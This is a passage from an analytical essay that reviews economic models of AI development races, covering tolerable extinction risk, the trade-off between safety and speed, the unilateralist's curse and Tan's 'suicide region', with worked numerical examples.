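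The company's rule has the same form, with 1 + *L*/*V* in place of *v*. Jones observes that *v* would be exactly 1 for people who valued every extra dollar equally. A company that maximises expected profit values dollars this way. If its value grew at the same 10%, such a company would accept risks up to 10%, including the 2% risk that the planner rejects.

How long the planner runs the AI at a 1% risk depends on how quickly extra consumption loses its value, which economists describe with a utility function. Under logarithmic utility, every doubling of consumption adds the same amount of wellbeing. The planner then runs the AI for 40 years, which multiplies consumption by 55 and brings a 33% chance of extinction. With a risk aversion of 2, each doubling adds only half as much wellbeing as the one before, so no amount of wealth can raise wellbeing above a fixed ceiling. The planner then stops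 after four and a half years, at a total risk of 4%. With a risk aversion of 3, the total risk is 2%.

Jones also considers a gamble taken only once, when the technology is introduced. Without AI, consumption grows by 2% a year. The table gives the highest chance of immediate extinction that the planner would accept.

| Risk aversion | 10% growth | Infinite consumption | 10% growth and half the death rate |
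|---|---|---|---|
| About 1 (logarithmic) | 35% | 93% | 57% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 7.1% | 29% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 2.6% | 26.5% |

Longer lives make far more difference than unlimited wealth once risk aversion reaches 2. In this model, halving the death rate raises life expectancy from 100 to 200 years, and extra years of life don't lose their value the way extra consumption does.

The same reasoning applies to a company's owners, who are mostly much richer than average. Jones notes that rich people should be less willing to gamble their lives for more consumption. By his formula, a person with a risk aversion of 2 who already consumes a hundred times the American average would accept a risk of at most about 0.07%, even for infinite consumption. If the AI would also halve the death rate, that limit rises to about 25%. So a rich owner who took a large gamble on AI would more plausibly be seeking a longer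 life, power or fame than money.

In *Existential Risk and Growth in AI Races*, Currie (2026) uses Jones's logarithmic case to work out when a winner would make the same choice as the planner. The leader can do so if it is far enough ahead that its rival gives up, which takes a lead of 3.6 years of AI use under Currie's main figures. Even the planner's choice gives only a 67% chance of survival, and with half that lead the chance falls to 25%. But Currie assumes the winner values consumption and survival just as the planner does, so the model leaves out the gap between private and social loss.

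### Stricter limits and spending on safety

Growiec and Prettner (2025), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, give a much stricter answer. They assume that AI would raise growth to 30% a year, that people discount the future at 3% a year and that risk aversion is 1.5. Their planner accepts an immediate risk of extinction only if it is below 0.28%, and accepts certain extinction only if it is delayed by at least 196 years. With logarithmic utility, the tolerable immediate risk rises to 45%.

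Much of the strictness comes from how they value life. They treat life at bare subsistence as no better than death, and their results imply that people now consume about 47,000 times the subsistence level, which would put subsistence for an American at roughly a dollar a year. With a risk aversion of 1.5, this makes a year of life worth about 430 years of consumption, compared with 6 in Jones's paper. Using Jones's value in the same calculation raises the tolerable risk from 0.28% to about 16%, so the 0.28% figure is a weak basis for saying how much danger a society should accept.

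Growiec and Prettner's stronger argument is that a few political leaders and heads of AI companies will probably make the choice, and that these people's careers suggest an unusually high tolerance for risk. If so, the caution of a typical person, or even a typical rich person, may be a poor guide to what a secure winner would do.

A society that expects AI to arrive anyway can still pay to make it safer, and Jones's 2025 paper calculates how much it should spend. If a person's life is valued at $10 million, avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000, which is more than a year of American output per person. Jones's main case assumes a 1% risk of extinction over ten years, half of which spending could remove. It also assumes that spending a full year's output would remove half of that removable part. Under these assumptions, the best choice is to spend 15.8% of output every year, which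 lowers the risk to 0.67%. This calculation counts only people alive today.

Jones then varied the assumptions at random in 10 million simulations. The best level of spending averaged 8.1% of output, but in a third of the runs it was zero, because the risk was very small or money did little to reduce it. The case for spending something is strong, but it depends on having useful safety work to fund.

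A lone developer would pay far less to remove a risk of extinction than everyone together would. After the $500 billion step, the company in the earlier example is worth $1.5 trillion, so removing a 1% risk is worth about $15 billion to it and its thousand owners, compared with $80 trillion to everyone together.

### Whether stopping is safe

The stopping rule assumes that a developer who stops is out of danger, as in Jones's model, where the planner faces no further risk after switching off the AI. Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2025) object in *Existential Risk and Growth* that stopping is also dangerous if any risky technology already exists. At a constant risk of 0.1% a year, the chance of survival is 37% over a thousand years and less than 1% over five thousand.

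An earlier draft of their paper, from 2024, gives the argument in more detail. If the danger comes from being at a certain level of technology, moving through that level faster reduces the total risk. At a risk of 0.5% a year, the chance of catastrophe is 22% over fifty years and 12% over twenty-five. Growth also makes people richer and more willing to pay for safety, so the yearly risk may rise and then fall. Trammell and Aschenbrenner conclude that the growth rate that minimises risk is typically above zero and could easily be high.

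This supports a developer pushing ahead less than it may seem. If each new advance brings its own danger, as it does when some unknown level of capability is fatal, making the advance sooner doesn't reduce the risk, and never making it avoids the risk. The argument for speed also requires everything that affects the danger to speed up together. Trammell and Aschenbrenner give an example in which safety measures improve on a fixed timetable while other technology accelerates, and the chance of long-term survival drops to zero. A developer that raises capability faster than safety work can keep up is much closer to that example than to the balanced growth they recommend.

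## How competition for a single prize lowers safety

A developer with a secure lead can wait for safety work to catch up. In a close race, firms that invest heavily in reducing risk may fall behind firms that put speed first, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*.

### Paying for speed with safety

*Racing to the precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, technical report 2013, journal article 2016) presents an early model of the trade-off between safety and speed, which later researchers have extended and disputed. In the model, *n* teams race to build the first very powerful AI. Each team is randomly assigned a capability *c*, equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and µ, and then chooses a level of safety *s*, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest score, *c* − *s*, builds its AI first. That AI works with probability *s* and causes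 a disaster with probability 1 − *s*.

The number µ measures how much capability matters compared with skipping precautions. If µ is 10, a team that abandons every precaution closes only a tenth of the gap between the weakest possible team and the strongest. If µ is 0.1, the weakest team can close the whole gap by giving up a tenth of its safety.

Each team's payoff is 1 if it wins safely, 0 if there is a disaster and 1 − *e* if a rival wins safely. Armstrong and colleagues call *e* enmity. A team with an *e* of 0 doesn't care who wins, and a team with an *e* of 1 thinks a rival's safe win is as bad as a disaster. They don't consider values above 1, so no team prefers a disaster to losing.

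If no team knows how capable any team is, including itself, all the teams choose the same *s*, and each wins with probability 1/*n*. Armstrong and colleagues thought AI research in 2013 was close to this state of ignorance, when organisations knew what resources they had but not how hard the problem was.

If one team lowers its safety by a small amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/µ. Winning is worth *s* to it and losing is worth *s*(1 − *e*), a difference of *se*, so the cut brings an expected gain of ε*se*/µ. The cost arises only if the team wins, which happens with probability 1/*n*, and its AI is then more likely to cause a disaster by ε. The expected cost is therefore ε/*n*. Teams stop cutting when the gain equals the cost:

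*se*/µ = 1/*n*, which gives *s* = µ/(*en*).

If µ is at least as large as *en*, cutting safety never pays and every team chooses complete safety.

With µ and *e* both equal to 1, two teams choose a safety of 0.5, and the chance of disaster is 50%. Five teams choose only 0.2, because each is less likely to win and so less likely to suffer from its own carelessness. The chance of disaster is then 80%. If *e* is 0.5 instead, two teams choose complete safety, and the chance of disaster is zero.

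In this model, the owners' wish to live lowers *e*. In a race whose winner will be worth $300 billion and whose loser will be worth nothing, *e* is 1 if the owners count only money, because losing leaves them with as little as a disaster would. But if they value their lives at $3 trillion in total, they have $3.3 trillion after winning safely, $3 trillion after losing safely and nothing after a disaster. The prize is then one-eleventh of what they have at stake, so *e* is 1/11. If µ is 1, up to eleven such teams could race and all would choose complete safety.

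So the objection that a disaster would kill the developer's own customers and owners is strong in this model, provided that cutting corners brings only a moderate advantage. But if µ is 0.1, a small cut in safety is enough to overtake almost any rival. Two teams whose owners value their lives at ten times the prize then choose a safety level of 0.55, which means they accept a 45% chance of disaster.

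### When rivals know each other's strength

Armstrong and colleagues found that the race is safest when developers know neither their own strength nor their rivals'. Real developers have some idea of their own strength, and they can test their rivals' products.

A team that knows only its own capability *x* chooses a safety of *x*/(*en* − *e* + 1), up to a maximum of 1. With two teams and an *e* of 1, this is half its capability. The stronger team always wins, and a very strong one chooses complete safety. A weak team neglects safety because its carelessness can hurt it only if it wins, and it seldom wins. The danger comes from races in which every team happens to be weak.

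When all the capabilities are public, the outcome depends on the gap Δ between the best team and the next. If the leader chooses a safety of *s*, the second team can overtake it only by reducing its own safety to just below *s* − Δ. Winning would then be worth about *s* − Δ to the second team, while letting the leader win is worth *s*(1 − *e*). The second team gains nothing by overtaking as long as *s* is no more than Δ/*e*, so the leader chooses *s* = Δ/*e*. With an *e* of 1 and a lead of 0.3, the chance of disaster is 70%. If the two teams are exactly equal, both choose no safety at all and disaster is certain. Neither can prevent it alone, because a team that took more care would lose to the one that took none.

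The table gives the chance of disaster for two teams, calculated from Armstrong and colleagues' formulas.

| *e* | µ | No team knows any capability | Each knows only its own | Both know both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 1 | 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 1 | 10 | 0% | 1.3% | 9.7% |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 1/11 | 1 | 0% | 39% | 9% |

When capability matters a lot, the danger from bitter rivals is greatest if they know each other's capability. Two teams are close in capability much more often than they are both weak, so at a µ of 10 this knowledge makes the danger about seven times greater.

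The bottom row describes owners who value their lives at ten times the prize. If each team knows only its own capability, the chance of disaster is 39%, even though neither has much to gain by winning, because a team that took more care would lose to weaker teams that take less. Making capabilities public is much safer for these owners, because the weaker team can see that it has lost and gives way unless the race is very close.

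### When luck helps to decide the winner

Armstrong and colleagues give victory to the highest score, however small the margin. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, information, and risk in international technology races*, add luck to a race between two states. If their scores are *k*₁ and *k*₂, the first state wins with probability

exp(*mk*₁)/(exp(*mk*₁) + exp(*mk*₂)).

Here *m* measures how decisive the race is. A state that is 0.1 ahead wins about 52% of the time if *m* is 1, 65% if *m* is 6, and 88% if *m* is 20. As *m* grows without limit, the contest approaches Armstrong and colleagues' model.

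Less decisive races are usually safer, since cutting safety improves the chance of winning by less. Luck also changes how information affects safety. In Emery-Xu and colleagues' main example, with an *e* of 0.9 and a µ of 1.44, public knowledge is more dangerous than private knowledge only when *m* is above about 6. Two rivals who know they are close cut safety drastically if the smallest lead wins, but restore it quickly once luck makes a small lead less valuable. A state that doesn't know where it stands has less reason to change its behaviour.

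Emery-Xu and colleagues compare the model with several historical races. In the late 1950s the US Air Force wrongly believed that the Soviet Union was far ahead in long-range missiles, and the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev encouraged the error by boasting about his factories. In 1961 the United States discovered that it had about 40 of these missiles and the Soviets had 4, but by 1965 it had built more than 1,000. This is good evidence that a state can race against a lead that doesn't exist, but it is little help in judging how racing affects safety, since the United States responded mainly by building more missiles.

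The atomic bomb is a closer match. In 1939 and 1940, estimates of the uranium needed for a bomb ranged from one pound to 44 tons, and physicists in several countries were still publishing important results. By 1942 the estimates had converged, and the American and British governments thought success was likely. The United States spent heavily to build the bomb quickly and eventually carried out its first test despite fears that it might ignite the atmosphere. Emery-Xu and colleagues expect a race to be decisive when the technology is a new version of an existing one. If better AI comes mostly from enlarging and refining current systems, the AI race may be dangerous in this way.

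They also drop the assumption that only the winner's system can cause a disaster. With no information, no luck, and *e* and µ both equal to 1, two rivals face a 50% chance of disaster if only the winner's safety counts and a 75% chance if the loser's counts equally. Each rival's precautions now provide only half of the protection it would have if it won, so it takes fewer.

### The least restrained developer sets the danger

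In Polborn's model, every developer ends up with a product and competes. Each chooses *x*, how loosely to restrict its AI, and a catastrophe follows if any developer's *x* reaches an unknown fatal level. The danger therefore depends only on the highest *x*. If there is no catastrophe, a developer's chance of winning is its own *x*^α divided by the sum of every developer's *x*^α. The larger α is, the more a small lead in *x* raises the chance of winning. Between two developers, the one with a 1% higher *x* wins 50.7% of the time if α is 3, 57% if it is 30 and 95% if it is 300.

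A developer that is more cautious than its least restrained rival can improve its chance of winning by loosening its restrictions to the rival's level. This adds no danger, because the rival has already created the same danger. In equilibrium, all the developers therefore choose the same *x*, even if some fear a catastrophe much more than others.

Only a developer that goes beyond this shared level adds to the danger. Suppose each developer values a catastrophe at −1, surviving without the prize at 0, and the prize at π, which can differ between developers. The developer with the largest π has the most to gain by pulling ahead. The shared level can last only if it is already so dangerous that even this developer doesn't want to go further, so the other developers' valuations make no difference. If the prize is worth 0.1 to one developer and 0.01 to another, both take the level of risk set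 by the first developer's valuation.

This result is a reason to doubt that a safety-minded company can make the race safer by joining it. However much the company cares about safety, its best strategy if it wants to win is to match the most reckless competitor.

Polborn works out an example in which risk rises in proportion to *x*. With *N* developers, the lowest chance of catastrophe *p* that they can sustain satisfies

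*p*/(1 − *p*) = απ(*N* − 1)/(*N*²(1 + π/*N*)).

With two developers and a π of 0.1 (for example, when owners value their lives at ten times the prize), *p* is 6.7% if α is 3 and 42% if α is 30. A much smaller prize can be just as dangerous if the contest is more decisive. When π is 0.01 and α is 300, *p* is about 43%.

For any prize above zero, a decisive enough contest leads every developer to drop all restraint. The risk has a ceiling below 100%, because the technology might be harmless at every level. Raising the level slightly adds danger at a limited rate, but it improves the chance of winning at a rate that grows without limit as the contest's decisiveness, α, increases. If the ceiling is 40% and the prize, π, is 0.1, two developers reach the ceiling once α is 28.

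Everyone dropping all restraint is also an equilibrium when α is small. If all the others have already done so, a developer that holds back gives up its chance of the prize without preventing any harm. Polborn argues that developers will settle on the equilibrium that is best for all of them, so the formula describes the safest one. If they don't trust one another to do that, the danger could be greater than the formula implies.

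### The most optimistic developer goes ahead

Developers in these models know how dangerous their choices are and take the risk anyway, so the models support the gamble version of the argument. The mistake version needs a reason to expect a serious misjudgment. One reason is that the more developers there are, the more likely it is that at least one will make such a misjudgment, even if each is usually right.

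Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist’s Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, consider a step that any one of several agents could take and that would affect them all. Each agent estimates the value of the step independently, and takes it if the estimate is positive. If the step is in fact harmful and each agent has a probability *p* of thinking it beneficial, the chance that at least one of *N* agents takes it is

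1 − (1 − *p*)^*N*.

If each of five developers has a 10% chance of seriously underestimating the danger, the chance that at least one does is 41% (1 − 0.9⁵). With ten developers, it is 65%.

This happens in the model even though the agents all want what is best for everyone and are too pessimistic as often as they are too optimistic. An agent who is too optimistic can act and decide the outcome for the whole group, even if the more pessimistic agents hold back. For example, many landowners in nineteenth-century Australia could have brought in wild rabbits. In 1859 one of them, Thomas Austin, imported a dozen or two, believing they could do little harm, and their descendants destroyed large areas of farmland.

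Polborn's model suggests that a race would make such an error worse. Two developers with a π of 0.1 and an α of 3 would accept a 6.7% chance of catastrophe if both judged it correctly. If one thinks the technology is half as dangerous as it is, it loosens its restrictions until it believes the chance is 6.7%, by which point the true chance is 13%. The other developer matches its rival even if it sees the error, because holding back alone would no longer make anyone safer.

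Agents who understand the curse can correct for it. Experienced bidders know that the winner of an auction is often the person who most overestimated the item's value, so they bid less than their own estimate. Bostrom and colleagues calculate a similar correction for a case where the true value and the agents' errors are both normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1. An agent acting alone should go ahead whenever its estimate is above zero. Each agent should require an estimate above 0.54 if there are two agents, and above 1 if there are four.

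A developer that applied this correction would ask why its competitors hadn't already taken the step. In a race, it can give itself the flattering answer that they are behind. A developer that makes the correction also loses the prize if a less thoughtful competitor doesn't make it.

The figure of 41% depends on the developers making their errors independently. In practice they hire from the same small group of researchers and use similar training methods. If all five relied on the same judgment, the chance of error would be only 10%, but no developer would disagree and raise the alarm. The true figure is probably between 10% and 41%, and I know of no good way to narrow it further.

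Institutions can also catch an optimist's mistake before it does much harm. Armstrong (2016), in *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse*, describes a researcher who finds a promising malaria drug that a computer has flagged for possible side effects. The researcher should pass the drug on, because later stages of testing exist to find such problems. Armstrong thinks the unilateralist's curse matters most for rare disasters, weakly regulated activities and new technologies, and that future AI belongs to all three groups. If a developer released a fatal system by mistake, there would be no later stage to catch the error.

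### Where the assumptions matter

These race models give a large advantage to a single winner, but several companies sell competing AI systems today, and a developer that comes second can still be very profitable, which lowers *e*. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) models two players who each choose between racing and a moratorium. A player that races and wins has a 15% chance of causing a catastrophe. Winning safely is worth 1, and losing safely is worth 1 − *W*. If two evenly matched players both hold back, each can expect 1 − *W*/2. Even if a player were certain to win by racing while the other held back, racing would be worth only 0.85, so neither has a reason to start unless *W* is above 0.3.

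Armstrong and colleagues also assume that every precaution slows a team down. But some safety work improves a product, such as training an agent not to delete its customer's files, and a developer can do that without falling behind. The trade-off they describe between safety and speed applies best to precautions that customers don't notice, such as an extra six months of testing before a release.

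Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, treats extra time as a safety measure in itself, because safety research continues while capability research slows down. In Gan's model, three labs start with AI that can automate the engineering of AI systems and race to build AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. The race takes 18 months, with a 75% chance of catastrophe along the way. If the labs instead follow a common rule chosen to maximise their joint payoff, they take 69 months and the chance falls to 4.1%. If the race isn't slowed but every lab has to devote 25% of its computing power to safety, up from 5%, the chance falls only to 53.6%.

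In Gan's model, labs go too fast because a faster lab is more likely to win the prize and because it bears only part of the danger it adds. If racing carries a 75% chance of catastrophe, removing both causes lowers it to 4.1%. Removing the contest for the prize first accounts for more than 90% of that drop. The contest's share is smaller if the other cause is removed first, and it averages 65% over the two orders. If racing carries a 25% chance of catastrophe instead, the average is 44%.

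The 18 months and the 75% come from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and Gan sets the strength of the contest so that the labs choose to race at that speed. The model therefore shows how much of the danger the prize would account for if companies raced as the scenario describes, but it can't show that the prize makes real companies race.

In the models of Armstrong and colleagues, Polborn and Gan, each developer makes one choice and keeps to it. In a race that lasts for years, however, developers can watch one another and respond. Armstrong and colleagues suggest that each team might then reduce its safety slightly, see the others do the same and reduce it again. But developers could also respond to a rival's restraint by showing restraint themselves.

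Fudenberg and Koh find that restraint is harder to sustain if a firm can hide its newest capabilities until it releases them. A firm that secretly speeds up can build a larger lead before its rival notices, which makes it more tempting to abandon a shared slowdown. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, where teams make a single decision, ignorance is the safest condition because no team learns that it is weak or that a rival is close. In a longer race, ignorance also means that careful firms can't tell whether their rivals are still being careful.

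## Why a firm may race even when the expected result is a loss

A developer that fears what its product might do can still justify building it on the grounds that a rival will build the same thing anyway. Fudenberg and Koh describe this reasoning as one of the obstacles to slowing down. It is probably sometimes an excuse, but it contains a correct calculation. Dropping out of the race doesn't remove the danger, because a rival's system could kill the developer's owners as easily as the developer's own system could. If the rival is going to build regardless, the developer can only choose between two dangerous options, joining the race or staying out.

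### Joining or staying out

Suppose that two developers could each build a very capable system. The first to succeed wins a prize worth 10, and the other gets 0. A catastrophe costs each of them 50, which includes the value the owners place on their lives. The chance of catastrophe is 30% whoever wins. If one developer is certain to build, the other has an even chance of beating it by joining the race. Joining is then worth

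0.3 × (−50) + 0.7 × 0.5 × 10 = −15 + 3.5 = −11.5.

Staying out is worth −15, because the rival's system brings the same 30% chance of death and the developer gives up its chance of the prize. So the developer joins the race, even though it expects a loss and would get 0 if nobody built anything.

A firm can avoid the loss from an ordinary bad investment by declining it. Suppose an oil company could drill a well with a 30% chance of a blowout that would cost it 50 and, if there were no blowout, a 50% chance of earning 10. It would refuse, because if a competitor drilled the well instead, the competitor would pay for any blowout. An AI catastrophe, however, would also harm the firms that had refused to race. In an interview with the University of Chicago Harris School of Public Policy, Dziuda gives this as the reason firms keep racing at an expected loss: they "may as well participate and hope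 to be the one that wins".

The developer faces the loss of 50 whether or not it joins, so that loss doesn't affect the choice. Joining adds only the 3.5, which comes from the cases where everyone survives and the developer wins. This gain shrinks as the chance of catastrophe rises, to 0.5 at 90% and zero at 100%. If taking part also reduced the developer's payoff by 1, joining would be worthwhile only if the chance of catastrophe were below 80%. This reasoning can therefore lead a developer to take a terrible gamble, but it doesn't support the deliberate version of the argument.

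The case for racing also depends on the rival building regardless. A developer that builds alone is sure to win but still faces the 30% danger, so building is worth 7 − 15 = −8, compared with 0 if neither builds. Neither developer would therefore build if it were sure that the other wouldn't. An unsure developer should join the race only if it thinks its rival is more than about 70% likely to build. Two developers could race only because each expects the other to, even though both would rather stop.

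Some heads of AI companies describe their position roughly this way. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) reports an exchange at the World Economic Forum in January 2026. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, answered "I think so" when asked if he would call for a pause that all his competitors were certain to join. Amodei said he would prefer that as well, but that an enforceable agreement would be very hard to reach. If firms can see one another stop, they may manage to stop together, and the risk of catastrophe then affects their decision again.

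A firm may also gain by staying out. Choi, Jeon and Menicucci (2026), in *AI Safety and Competition*, find that competition can lead firms to deploy too early, but can also lead them to hold back and let rivals experiment. In the example, suppose a developer that stayed out could copy the winner's system once it had proved safe. If copying were worth more than 5, staying out would be better, because joining adds 3.5, which is 0.7 × 5. This matters less if the winner can keep latecomers out of the market.

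### When joining changes the danger

So far, the assumed chance of catastrophe has been 30% whether or not the second developer joins. This assumption favors joining, because it leaves out the effect of a new competitor on the first developer, who then has a reason to hurry and drop precautions. Joining may well raise the danger for everybody.

If the chance of catastrophe with two developers is *q*, joining is worth

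−50*q* + 5(1 − *q*) = 5 − 55*q*.

Staying out is still worth −15, so joining is the better choice as long as *q* is below 20/55, or about 36%. The developer would be willing to raise everyone's chance of dying by up to six percentage points for an even chance at the prize. At a *q* of exactly 36%, joining would improve its own expected result by only 0.2 and lower its rival's from −8 to −14.8.

The size of the catastrophe now matters. If the owners valued their lives so highly that they counted a catastrophe as a loss of 500, staying out would be worth −150 and joining would be worth 5 − 505*q*. They would join only if *q* was below 30.7%, so they would accept less than one extra percentage point of danger. But the wish to live gives owners a reason to hold back only if they think that their own decision affects the danger. A company that wants to race has an obvious motive for thinking that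 the danger is the same whatever it does.

Gan estimates that if one of the three labs in that model adopts the pace that would be best for all three together, the other two also slow down, but only part of the way. The danger falls by much less than it would if all three did the same. So the argument that "someone else will" is partly right in this model, but each lab's speed still makes a difference.

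### Splitting a fixed pool of resources

*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) shows how every firm in an industry can end up racing at an expected loss. Firms in the model compete to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system that can match or surpass people at a wide range of mental work. Each firm divides limited resources between speed and safety, so putting more into safety delays AGI.

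In the model, fragmentation means dividing the same total resources among more firms. It leads the firms together to spend more on speed and less on safety, so AGI arrives sooner and is more likely to be fatal when it does. A firm can expect to gain from AGI as long as the market is below a critical size. Above that size, AGI has a negative expected value, but the firms race anyway.

A simplified example without the timing shows how such a cutoff can arise. Suppose *N* equal firms each spend a share *x* of their resources on speed. A firm's chance of winning is its share of total spending on speed, and the chance of catastrophe equals the winner's *x*. The payoffs are still 10 for winning safely, 0 for losing safely and −50 for a catastrophe.

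If one firm raises its *x* by a small amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε(*N* − 1)/(*N*²*x*). Winning is worth 10(1 − *x*) more than losing, because the prize is only any use if there is no catastrophe. The extra danger matters only if the firm wins, which happens with probability 1/*N*, and it then costs 60ε, since 60 is the difference between winning safely and a catastrophe. Firms stop shifting resources to speed when the gain equals the cost, which gives

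(1 − *x*)/*x* = 6*N*/(*N* − 1).

The last column of the table shows a firm's expected result if it left the race and the remaining firms adjusted to its absence.

| Firms | Chance of catastrophe | Expected result for each firm | Expected result of leaving |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 7.7% | 0.8 | About 0 |
| 3 | 10.0% | −2.0 | −3.8 |
| 5 | 11.8% | −4.1 | −5.6 |
| 10 | 13.0% | −5.7 | −6.5 |

When two firms race, both can expect to gain. With three, each expects to lose 2, and all of them would be better off if nobody built AGI. But all three stay in the race, because a firm that left would expect to lose 3.8. The other two would keep racing, with a 7.7% chance of catastrophe, and one of them would take the prize. The critical market size in this example is between two and three firms.

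Each firm's expected result falls below zero as firms join because each extra firm makes the race more dangerous and also cuts every firm's chance of winning. Most of the drop between two firms and three comes from the lower chance of winning. Even if the chance of catastrophe had stayed at 7.7%, adding the third firm would have reduced each firm's expected result from 0.8 to about −0.8.

Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues also find that giving every firm more resources always brings AGI sooner. The extra resources make AGI more dangerous when the number of firms is above the critical size, but can make it safer when the number is below it, because firms can then increase their safety work as well as their speed.

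The model's result about fragmentation applies when more firms divide a fixed pool of resources, as when a team leaves a large lab with a share of its computing power. Newcomers usually bring their own investors, which enlarges the pool. Such an entrant increases both the number of firms and the total they can spend, so we can't determine its effect from the fragmentation result alone.

### Tan's suicide region

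A developer that has joined the race must also decide when to deploy its system. Tan treats this as a preemption game, in which either of two players can move at any time and the first to move gains a lasting advantage. Tan is thinking of states such as the United States and China, but the calculation is the same for two companies.

The value of the system, *V*, changes unpredictably over time. Meanwhile safety research raises π, the chance that the system will be safe. After τ years of research,

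π = 1 − e^(−λτ),

where λ measures how quickly the research progresses. If λ is 0.1, π is about 10% after one year and 70% after twelve. A player that deploys immediately, with no research at all, is almost certain to cause a catastrophe.

The player that deploys first, the leader, pays a cost *I*. A catastrophe costs each player *D*. If the follower gets nothing from a safe deployment, the two payoffs are

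- leader: π*V* − (1 − π)*D* − *I*
- follower: −(1 − π)*D*

Leading is better than following whenever π*V* is greater than *I*. The loss *D* doesn't affect the comparison because both players suffer it equally, whichever deploys. Tan calls this the cancellation effect.

A player with no rival would compare leading with 0 instead, so *D* would still affect its decision. It would deploy only if *V* was above (*I* + (1 − π)*D*)/π. If π is 70%, *D* is 50 and *I* is 1, a lone player waits until the system is worth 22.9. A player with a rival can't wait that long. If it plans to deploy at 22.9, its rival does better by deploying at 22, and the first player then does better by deploying at 21. This continues down to a value of 1.4, where being first is only just worth the cost.

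Tan calls the range between these two values, where players deploy at an expected loss, the suicide region. With a prize of 10, well inside the region, the leader expects −9 and the follower expects −15, so both want to lead, although each would refuse to deploy if it had no rival. A worse catastrophe would widen the region. If the catastrophe were ten times worse, the top would rise from 22.9 to about 216 and the bottom would stay at 1.4.

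In nuclear deterrence, by contrast, a state that decides against a first strike normally survives, so holding back is worth about 0 and the harm from war stays in the comparison. With the same numbers, a first strike would be worthwhile only if victory was worth more than 22.9, or more than 216 if the war was ten times as destructive. Tan argues that this is why fear of destruction could keep the peace in the Cold War but can't in an AI race.

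The name "suicide region" is a little misleading, because neither player has a safe alternative. Each compares −9 with −15, just as the developer in the earlier example compared −11.5 with −15. *D* cancels out because Tan assumes that when one player waits, its rival still deploys at the same moment, with the same chance of disaster, so waiting can't make anybody safer. If both players waited another year, π would rise to about 73%, each would expect to lose 13.6 from a catastrophe instead of 15, and *D* would matter again. Tan argues that the race has already begun, so a player should take its rival's acceleration for granted. That may be true of a rival about to deploy, but it is much harder to believe of one that is still years away.

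Tan then drops the assumption that the players think they are equally safe. Suppose each believes that its own system has an 80% chance of being safe and that its rival's has only 70%. A player now expects 8 − 10 − 1 = −3 from leading and still expects −15 from following. Leading is better by 12, of which 5 comes from the lower chance of catastrophe. Tan calls this 5 the saviour premium. The premium alone would make a player deploy even if the system earned nothing. It grows with *D*, so the players most afraid of a catastrophe have the strongest reason to hurry.

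Tan says that Amodei, Musk and Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, have all justified their companies' part in the race in roughly this way. But both players can believe this about themselves, and at most one of them can be right. If each system really has a 70% chance of being safe, the premium does not exist, yet both players still rush because they believe in it. This version also depends less on profit, since a charity with the same beliefs would race too.

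### Whether a warning would slow the race

Tan predicts that a smaller AI disaster would do little by itself to make developers more cautious before a fatal one, though many people expect it to. Tan's examples include a trading agent that sets off a worldwide financial crash and a system that cuts the power to hospitals while balancing an electricity grid. Such a disaster might convince players that a catastrophe would be worse than they had thought, but how bad it would be, *D*, has cancelled out of their decision. The disaster might even speed them up if each thinks itself the safer one. Tan thinks a warning would help only if it led governments to change what the players stand to gain or lose.

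But people already know that human extinction would be bad, so a disaster such as a power cut would be less likely to change their estimate of *D* than to convince them that these systems fail more often than they had believed, which means a lower π. Deploying first is worthwhile only if *V* is above *I*/π, so if players lowered their estimate of π from 70% to 35%, the bottom of the suicide region would rise from 1.4 to 2.9.

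With a prize of 10, this still wouldn't stop them. They would hold back only if they put the chance of a safe outcome below 10%. So Tan's prediction holds in this example, because the prize is large compared with the cost of deploying. If the two were closer, a warning could deter developers. It could also deter those who believe that their own haste adds to the danger, since they would weigh the loss from a catastrophe when deciding.

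Tan points out that the race between the United States and China accelerated in 2024 and 2025, just when experts were warning of extinction. That is consistent with the model, but it could also have happened because companies and governments didn't believe the warnings. To tell the two explanations apart, one would need to know what the people in charge thought the risk was.

### How many rivals are worst

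Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find that a race becomes more dangerous as more firms enter it. In Polborn's earlier paper, a race can be most dangerous with two developers, with each additional one making it safer. Polborn worked on both papers, so the results more likely differ because of their assumptions than because of who wrote them.

The first two rows of the table use the formulas from Armstrong and colleagues, with capability and precautions mattering equally (a µ of 1). The last two use Polborn's formulas, with the α of 3 from Polborn's example.

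| Chance of catastrophe with | 2 developers | 3 | 5 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only the winner's system dangerous, bitter rivals who know nobody's capability | 50% | 67% | 80% | 90% |
| Only the winner's system dangerous, lives worth ten times the prize, each knows its own capability | 39% | 37% | 39% | 50% |
| Least restrained system sets the danger, lives worth ten times the prize | 6.7% | 6.1% | 4.5% | 2.6% |
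| Least restrained system sets the danger, owners count only money | 60% | 67% | 71% | 73% |

In Armstrong and colleagues' model, and in *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021), which uses the same rule, extra rivals reduce the expected harm from any one team's carelessness, because a careless team does harm only if it wins. The second row has a small exception. A third team makes it more likely that at least one team is strong, and strong teams can take more precautions. This slightly outweighs the extra competition with three teams, but not with ten.

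In Polborn's model, developers hold back more as their number grows. A developer that loosens its restrictions beyond everyone else's can kill itself whether or not it wins. Having more rivals doesn't reduce that danger, since dying is just as bad for the developer however many others die too. But it does reduce the benefit of loosening restrictions, because a small lead is less likely to beat nine rivals than one.

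This result requires owners who value their lives more than the prize. Polborn assumes that they do, on the grounds that almost nobody would accept an even chance of winning the prize or setting off a catastrophe. But suppose the owners counted only money. Losing the race would then be as bad for them as dying, and the formula for the chance of catastrophe *p* would become

*p*/(1 − *p*) = α(*N* − 1)/*N*,

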